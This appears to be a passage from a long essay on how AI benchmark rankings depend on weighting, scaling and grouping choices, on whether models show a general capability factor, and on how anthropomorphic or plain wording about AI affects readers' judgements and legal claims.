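Moving eight percentage points of weight from science to knowledge work puts Mistral Large 4 ahead. An equal split is no easier to justify than the other two, even though it looks neutral. It also depends on how the tests are grouped. If Artificial Analysis had put coding and science into one category ("technical work") and kept equal weights, coding and science would each count for less.

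The way an index converts scores can also change how much an evaluation counts. Artificial Analysis rates office work in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. This evaluation makes up 15 per cent of the index, so a lead of 200 Elo points adds 1.5 points to the total. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that to 3 points without changing the official weight. Like the choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure, the divisor affects the result but is easy to overlook.

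The definition also includes penalties. One of the nine evaluations, AutomationBench-AA, tests whether a model can carry out office routines across several apps. A model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule, such as changing something it should have left alone. Suppose one model reaches 90 per cent of the objectives in every task but breaks a rule in a quarter of them, while a more careful model reaches 70 per cent and never breaks one. The careful model wins 70 to 67.5, but would lose 90 to 70 without the penalty.

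The choice of judge may matter too. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. For office tasks, Artificial Analysis therefore draws its judges from a panel of three models by different companies, which should reduce bias towards any one of them but cannot correct a preference that all three share.

### Whether models have a general factor

Combining benchmarks makes sense only if each one measures what its name suggests. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) examined this by having 29 experts review papers on 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract properties with vague or disputed definitions, such as reasoning or safety. Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

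Benchmark tasks often have the problem of requiring several abilities at once. If a logic benchmark requires a complicated answer format, a model may reason correctly and still fail by getting the format wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers first define the property they want to measure, then show that the tasks represent it. Psychologists had faced the same demand for construct validity decades earlier.

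The best reply is that flaws in single benchmarks matter less if different benchmarks give similar results. A data insight from Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put all models in the same order. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in programming, the weight given to each benchmark matters less, and something like Spearman's general factor may underlie the scores.

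Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method, related to factor analysis, finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, similar to the share in human test batteries. All its main weights were positive and of similar size, as expected of a general factor.

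But the passage of time produces correlations as well. Suppose a company releases two models a year for three years, and tests each on mathematics and on programming:

| Year | Mathematician's model | Programmer's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 in mathematics, 20 in programming | 20 in mathematics, 24 in programming |
| 2 | 44 in mathematics, 40 in programming | 40 in mathematics, 44 in programming |
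| 3 | 64 in mathematics, 60 in programming | 60 in mathematics, 64 in programming |

Across all six models, the rank correlation between mathematics and programming is 0.83, but within every year, the model that is better at one is worse at the other. Epoch AI accepts in a later note that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations because models released years apart differ on almost any task. It adds that current models differ on some benchmarks that correlate strongly overall.

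Companies and testers run most models on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled in missing scores based on the most similar models before the analysis. This is a common method, but it may make the models look more alike than they are.

Other researchers have found different structures. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes an AI evaluation project, contrasts a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from that year by Ilić that found only one. The factors depend on which models and tests the analysis includes, as they do in psychology.

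Epoch also found a weaker second component, which it named "Claudiness". Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all Claude models. The component was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on programming and the later reversal between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

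Even a strong general factor could have two explanations, which Epoch calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single ability underlies all the tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. A developer could help distinguish the two by no longer training a model in mathematics, because the model's mathematical ability should keep rising with its other abilities only in the deep case.

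Epoch considered Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent explanation, and thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data was stronger evidence. That spending does not settle the question, because training on one kind of task may also help with others. The author suggested testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly what those data contain.

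A general factor is still useful for some purposes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, uses a single scale to forecast progress and look for sudden accelerations. This works because models from different years differ far more in overall ability than in their individual strengths and weaknesses. The factor is least useful for ranking the best models of the same month, the comparison most buyers and journalists want. Those models are close together on the common scale, so their particular strengths decide the order.

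The scale also works badly for comparing models with people, because no single order of difficulty fits both. Most people find abstract puzzles like those in the original ARC easy but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many language models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles.

### A language model, a robot policy and a soft gripper

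Every system in these correlations takes its tests through text or images. A soft gripper cannot take any of these tests. A robot policy, the program that turns what a robot senses into movements, can take only those that involve movement. A shared unit would have to apply to all three kinds of system.

Energy use is one possible measure, as in the comparison of walking robots, but it measures efficiency only when the machines do the same job. Any product can be valued in money, but a gripper's value changes with wages and the price of the goods it handles. Legg and Hutter's measure cannot score a piece of silicone or a passive walker.

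The share of successful attempts is more promising if all three systems contribute to the same task. Suppose a robot packs eggs. With a stiff gripper and a simple program, it packs 40 per cent of them without breaking any. An engineer then replaces one part at a time:

| | Simple program | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff gripper | 40% | 80% |
| Soft gripper | 80% | 90% |

The soft gripper adds 40 points to the simple program but only 10 to the learned policy, because both improvements prevent many of the same accidents. The policy likewise adds 40 points with the stiff gripper and 10 with the soft one. Whichever part the engineer installs first therefore appears four times as valuable as the other. Averaging over both orders gives each part 25 points, a fair division of the credit for this task.

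The engineer could include a language model in the same way, for example by having it read customers' orders and send the policy the number of eggs to pack. Its contribution might be large if the orders are complicated and zero if every box holds six eggs. The experiment measures how much each part contributes to one machine doing one job. It does not show that a gripper and a policy that each add 25 points are equally intelligent, and the numbers could be very different if the machine packed bricks.

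### What a fair comparison has to state

Most of the reversals described here would cause little confusion if people reported their choices along with the result. A reader needs at least the following:

- the property that the comparison is about, and the reason for thinking that the tasks measure it
- the exact version of each system, its effort setting, its harness and its tools
- who chose the tasks and weights, and whether they did so before they saw the results
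- how the graders treated partly finished work, mistakes and broken rules
- the date and version of the test, with a margin of error
- whether the order stays the same under other reasonable choices

An unchanged model's score can still change over time. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index shortly after its release and 169 in October, because Epoch recalculates the index as new results arrive. Raschka points out that when scores come from different versions of the Intelligence Index, the difference may come from the tests as well as the models.

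The last item on the list is the most likely to change a headline. ARC Prize has promised to report clearly labeled results from both harnesses, so readers can check whether a ranking depends on memory. A fair report on Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would state that Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch's own work with partial credit, that neither model met the standard for employees on any task, and that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx.

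## How wording raises or lowers claims about machines, 1976 to 2026

A comparison can state its tasks, weights and harness and still mislead through the words it uses to describe the scores. For example, a model that does well on a "reasoning" benchmark may not reason in the way a reader imagines. AI researchers have criticised one another for such wording since the 1970s. More recent experiments have tested whether it changes readers' views, and the results only partly support the critics.

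### A routine called UNDERSTAND

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) criticized programmers for naming parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do, and called such names "wishful mnemonics". Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, lists "theorem", "understand" and "is a" among his targets. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. In a passage quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott warned that such a programmer may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He proposed calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince someone that G0034 understands anything.

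Suppose a program reads "The dog bit the postman" and stores BIT(DOG, POSTMAN). If a user asks who bit the postman, the program looks for an entry that fits BIT(?, POSTMAN) and prints DOG. If a programmer renames the symbols, the program stores G1(G2, G3) and answers G1(?, G3) with G2. It works the same way, but it no longer looks as if it knows anything about dogs. People who see the first version know that bites hurt, and they may credit the program with that knowledge. But if the user asks whether the postman was hurt, neither version has an entry to match.

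McDermott used the same test on semantic networks, which store knowledge as labelled links between concepts. *Truly Part of You*, from the Sequences, gives the example of a network in which HAPPINESS "is a" STATE-OF-MIND. If someone renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the network records only that HAPPINESS is a G1073. By Newell and Simon's standard, the word HAPPINESS designates nothing, because the program cannot use it to affect happiness or respond to it.

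Replacing the names inside a program with meaningless ones removes the meaning that readers supply, but it cannot prove that the program lacks understanding. A program that could answer thousands of varied questions about dogs, bites and injuries would answer them equally well after the change. McDermott was less hostile to his colleagues than the paper's title suggests. He ended by calling most AI workers responsible people and predicted that other fields would turn out to have "equally bad faults".

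### Later versions of the complaint

Bezdek made the same point about neural networks in 1992 with the phrase "seductive semantics". His examples were "neural", "self-organizing", "machine learning", "adaptive" and "cognitive". Two years later he used such a word himself, when he made adaptivity one of his criteria for computational intelligence. In 2018 Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt listed the misuse of language among troubling trends in machine learning research. They objected to technical terms whose everyday meaning suggests more than the research has established.

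*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which Melanie Mitchell listed wishful mnemonics as one of five fallacies about AI. Her example was a program that extracts information from texts, which people naturally describe as "reading" them. The mistake is to conclude from that word, without checking, that the program does much the same as a human reader. Mitchell doesn't object to the comparison itself, because she considers analogies central to intelligence.

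In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) use the term "glosslighting" for a practice that can help a misleading word survive criticism. A researcher or company gives a familiar word, such as "reasoning", a narrow technical definition. The public understands the word in its usual sense and is impressed. If someone objects that the machine does not really reason, the researcher can reply that the word was meant only in its technical sense. One of their examples is the paper that introduced "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but used the phrase "elicits reasoning" in its title.

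LaCroix and colleagues are concerned with the foreseeable effects of a word, so their account doesn't require researchers to intend to deceive anyone. This makes it more plausible, but they then need evidence of those effects, and their argument is mainly conceptual. They also make the strong claim that artificial intelligence as companies now advertise it "does not exist". Whether that is true depends on how intelligence is defined. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, even a crude learning program has some intelligence.

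Words can also be used only as decoration. Brock cites a paper that has "embodied" and "intelligence" in its title but uses neither word in its text, and removing them would leave the research unchanged. He complains that some people in his field use terms like "intelligence" as "marketing gimmicks", though one paper is not enough to tell how common this is.

### Human-like wording in papers and headlines

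Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured how often writers describe technology as if it were a person. Their program takes a sentence about a system, hides the words for the system, and has a language model estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. The score for the sentence is

score = log(probability of human pronouns / probability of non-human pronouns)

The human pronouns include "he" and "she", and the non-human ones include "it". A score of 0 means both kinds are equally likely, and a score of 1 means human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely. A random sample of sentences averaged −3.28, so non-human pronouns were about 27 times as likely. A sentence in which a system "must decide" whether to admit or reject a job scores high, while one about training a model scores low.

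Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics, published between 2007 and 2023, and to 55,000 in computational linguistics. The wording became steadily more human-like in both collections, and papers about language models had some of the most human-like wording. Almost 14,000 news headlines about papers in the first collection used much more human-like wording than the abstracts.

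A sentence can use human-like wording without exaggerating. One of the high-scoring sentences says that large language models "don't actually think", and another reports that an AI system defeated human players. Machines also began doing more of what people do, such as answering questions, over the same years, so part of the rise in human-like wording may reflect accurate description. This is a weaker explanation for the gap between headlines and abstracts, because both describe the same research.

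### Whether a label changes people's judgement

If wording misleads people, they should judge the same system differently under different names. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) tested this in two experiments, mostly with people in Britain. In the first, 397 participants each rated one of ten names on scales from 1 to 5, without seeing any description of the system.

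Participants rated "artificial intelligence" the most human-like, with an average of 2.39, against 1.65 for "computer". But even 2.39 is below the middle of the scale, so most people did not think of AI as very human. They rated a "computer" higher for general competence (4.23) than "artificial intelligence" (4.01) or a "sophisticated statistical model" (3.44). They also compared the system with humans at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, and the choice of name made no significant difference to those comparisons.

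In the second experiment, 622 people read about a decision that affected a worker called Chris. In one version, the decision-maker assigned him a machine part to check. In the other, it evaluated his performance from recordings of his phone calls with customers. The participants then rated their trust in the decision-maker from 1 to 7:

| Decision-maker | Trust in evaluating Chris | Trust in assigning his work |
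|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

People trusted "artificial intelligence" least for evaluating Chris. Their trust in it was 1.19 points lower than in a "sophisticated statistical model", or about one standard deviation, which is a large effect for a change of name. This goes against the idea that calling something AI makes people trust it more. For assigning work, people trusted the statistical model least. The task mattered more than the name, since trust in "artificial intelligence" was almost 2.5 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating it.

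These differences can affect research as well as public opinion. An earlier study by Min Kyung Lee had found that people didn't trust a manager and an algorithm significantly differently when the task was to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot". With each of the other four names, including Lee's word "algorithm", people trusted the manager significantly more.

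The participants may not have been mistaken. "Robot" and "statistical model" usually refer to different things, so someone who knows nothing else about a system may reasonably use its name as a clue. The experiment shows that names affect judgement when people have little other information, but it does not show that either name misleads them.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, gave participants more information. They invented 16 products, such as a shopping assistant and a self-driving truck, and wrote two short descriptions of each. One used human-like wording, for example presenting the product as something that thinks, acts on its own or communicates, and the other avoided such wording. The 954 participants, mainly from South Africa and Britain, saw two products at a time, one described in each way, and chose the one they would trust more.

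When people imagined using the products themselves, they chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times (51 per cent to 49), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The wording did affect choices for some products. People chose the human-like description about 56 per cent of the time for recommendation systems and personal assistants, but preferred the plain one for an automated legal adviser called Judy. Many explained their choices by what could go wrong. One participant, for example, would rather trust AI to transport goods than to transport people.

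Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested much longer texts. They had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of the texts used human-like wording, but the content was otherwise the same. For example, one version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions such as who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers.

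The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect. When the researchers combined the answers for the two technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

People's views could change in one session. Another 97 participants read articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards they had a more negative view of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor in favour of the change in their view of AI's effect on society was about 147,000. What a text claims about AI therefore seems to matter much more than whether its verbs are human-like.

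The three studies are compatible if wording matters less when people know more about a system. Langer's participants had only a name or a short scenario, Inie's had a product description, and Hou's had several pages. But the studies also changed different things. Hou's plain texts still contained phrases such as "today's AI boom", so the experiment did not test the effect of dropping the term "AI". None of the studies followed people over years of reading headlines, and Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure could have a larger effect.

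These results are weaker than some of the critics' claims. Emily Bender and Nanna Inie, who both worked on the experiment with the invented products, write in Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* that human-like wording "promotes misplaced trust" and over-sells systems. Their experiment found no general increase in trust, though the wording may have these effects for particular products or over a long time.

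### False claims and vague ones

Companies can also make false claims about AI, and regulators have begun to penalise this. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) completed a settlement in which DoNotPay paid $193,000 over its advertising of "the world's first robot lawyer". The same year the FTC also acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was 53 per cent accurate in tests on general text, little better than chance.

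Workado's accuracy claim was easy to refute because anyone with a set of texts of known origin can test it. DoNotPay's term "robot lawyer" is vaguer, but people roughly agree on what lawyers do, so the FTC was able to treat it as a claim that the service could match a human lawyer. The FTC objected that DoNotPay had never tested this.

Intelligence has no agreed definition, so a regulator would have to choose one before testing OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is the world's most intelligent model, or an executive's announcement that AGI has arrived. American law generally allows boasts that are too vague to check. A company may therefore run a greater legal risk by publishing an exact accuracy figure than by calling its product intelligent, although the figure is more useful to customers.

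### How wording understates what machines can do

Critics of exaggeration can make the opposite mistake. "It only predicts the next word" is true of a language model that can barely finish a sentence and of one that can prove a theorem, so the description doesn't distinguish between them. LaCroix and colleagues object to the word "hallucination" because a model that invents a citation is producing a likely sequence of words, given its training, rather than perceiving anything. The objection to the word is fair, but a model produces correct citations the same way, so the explanation leaves out whether the citation is real, which matters most to someone who wants to rely on it.

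People also understate what machines can do when they stop calling a program AI once it works, as McCarthy complained. Chollet's defence of the critics gives a good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, but the best chess programs still beat every human. Calling a machine "not really intelligent" does not show that it cannot do the work.

Millhouse and colleagues cite Marvin Minsky's observation that people think effortful tasks require more intelligence than tasks they do automatically. Calculus therefore seems harder than riding a bicycle or appreciating a joke. Someone who judges machines this way will overrate a program that does calculus and underrate a robot that rides a bicycle.

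Recent forecasts suggest that underestimating AI has been the more common error. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

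Todd's comparison shows that distrusting every strong claim is risky. A reader who dismissed the company leaders' forecasts as advertising and relied on the superforecasters instead would have been further from the truth. The forecasting errors concern the speed of progress, however, and the comparison does not show that cautious wording caused them.

### Whether plainer terms would help

Some critics want to abandon the term "AI". Emily Tucker, who directs a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school, said in 2022 that she would stop using it. In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues urge researchers, developers and policymakers to name the particular system they mean. They base their argument on military technology, where "AI" can refer to a program that recognises faces, a weapon that steers itself or software that plans deliveries.

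Their main reason is that an objection to one system may not apply to another. Clearview AI, for example, built its face-recognition system with billions of images it collected from the internet. People can object that this was legally doubtful and that the system's reliability is unclear, but neither objection applies to a program that schedules truck repairs. Even a single product may need several descriptions. Palantir's MetaConstellation uses one kind of model to track vehicles in images and another to search texts, and sends alerts based on rules that users write. A commander can read such a rule and see why it triggered an alert, but cannot inspect an image model in the same way.

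This is good advice for debates about what a system should be allowed to do, but it doesn't remove the need for a general term. Wood and colleagues had to define AI to discuss it in their own article. They rejected one influential definition, which concerns agents that "do the right thing", partly because a toaster does the right thing when it toasts bread. They chose one that requires a system to learn from data and improve its own behaviour. Read strictly, that definition excludes the military's early decision-support systems, which relied on decision trees and which many people at the time would have called AI.

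Plain terms can also mislead. Inie and colleagues prefer "probabilistic automation" to "AI", and in plain terms they described an email assistant called Cameron as "powered by automatic pattern matching". One participant wrote that they would trust Cameron with their data "more than any AI", without realising that it was meant to be AI. Another preferred a legal product because they thought it did not use neural networks. Because of the plain descriptions, neither applied their opinions about AI to the product. Such a description could also mislead a customer who wants to know whether a product falls under the EU's AI Act.

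A writer can avoid both problems by keeping the familiar label and adding what the system does and how well it does it. For example, a company could describe its product as "an AI program that sorts email, and put 3 of 100 urgent messages in the wrong folder in our test." Customers can then decide whether three misfiled messages are too many, whereas "an intelligent assistant that understands your priorities" gives them nothing to check.
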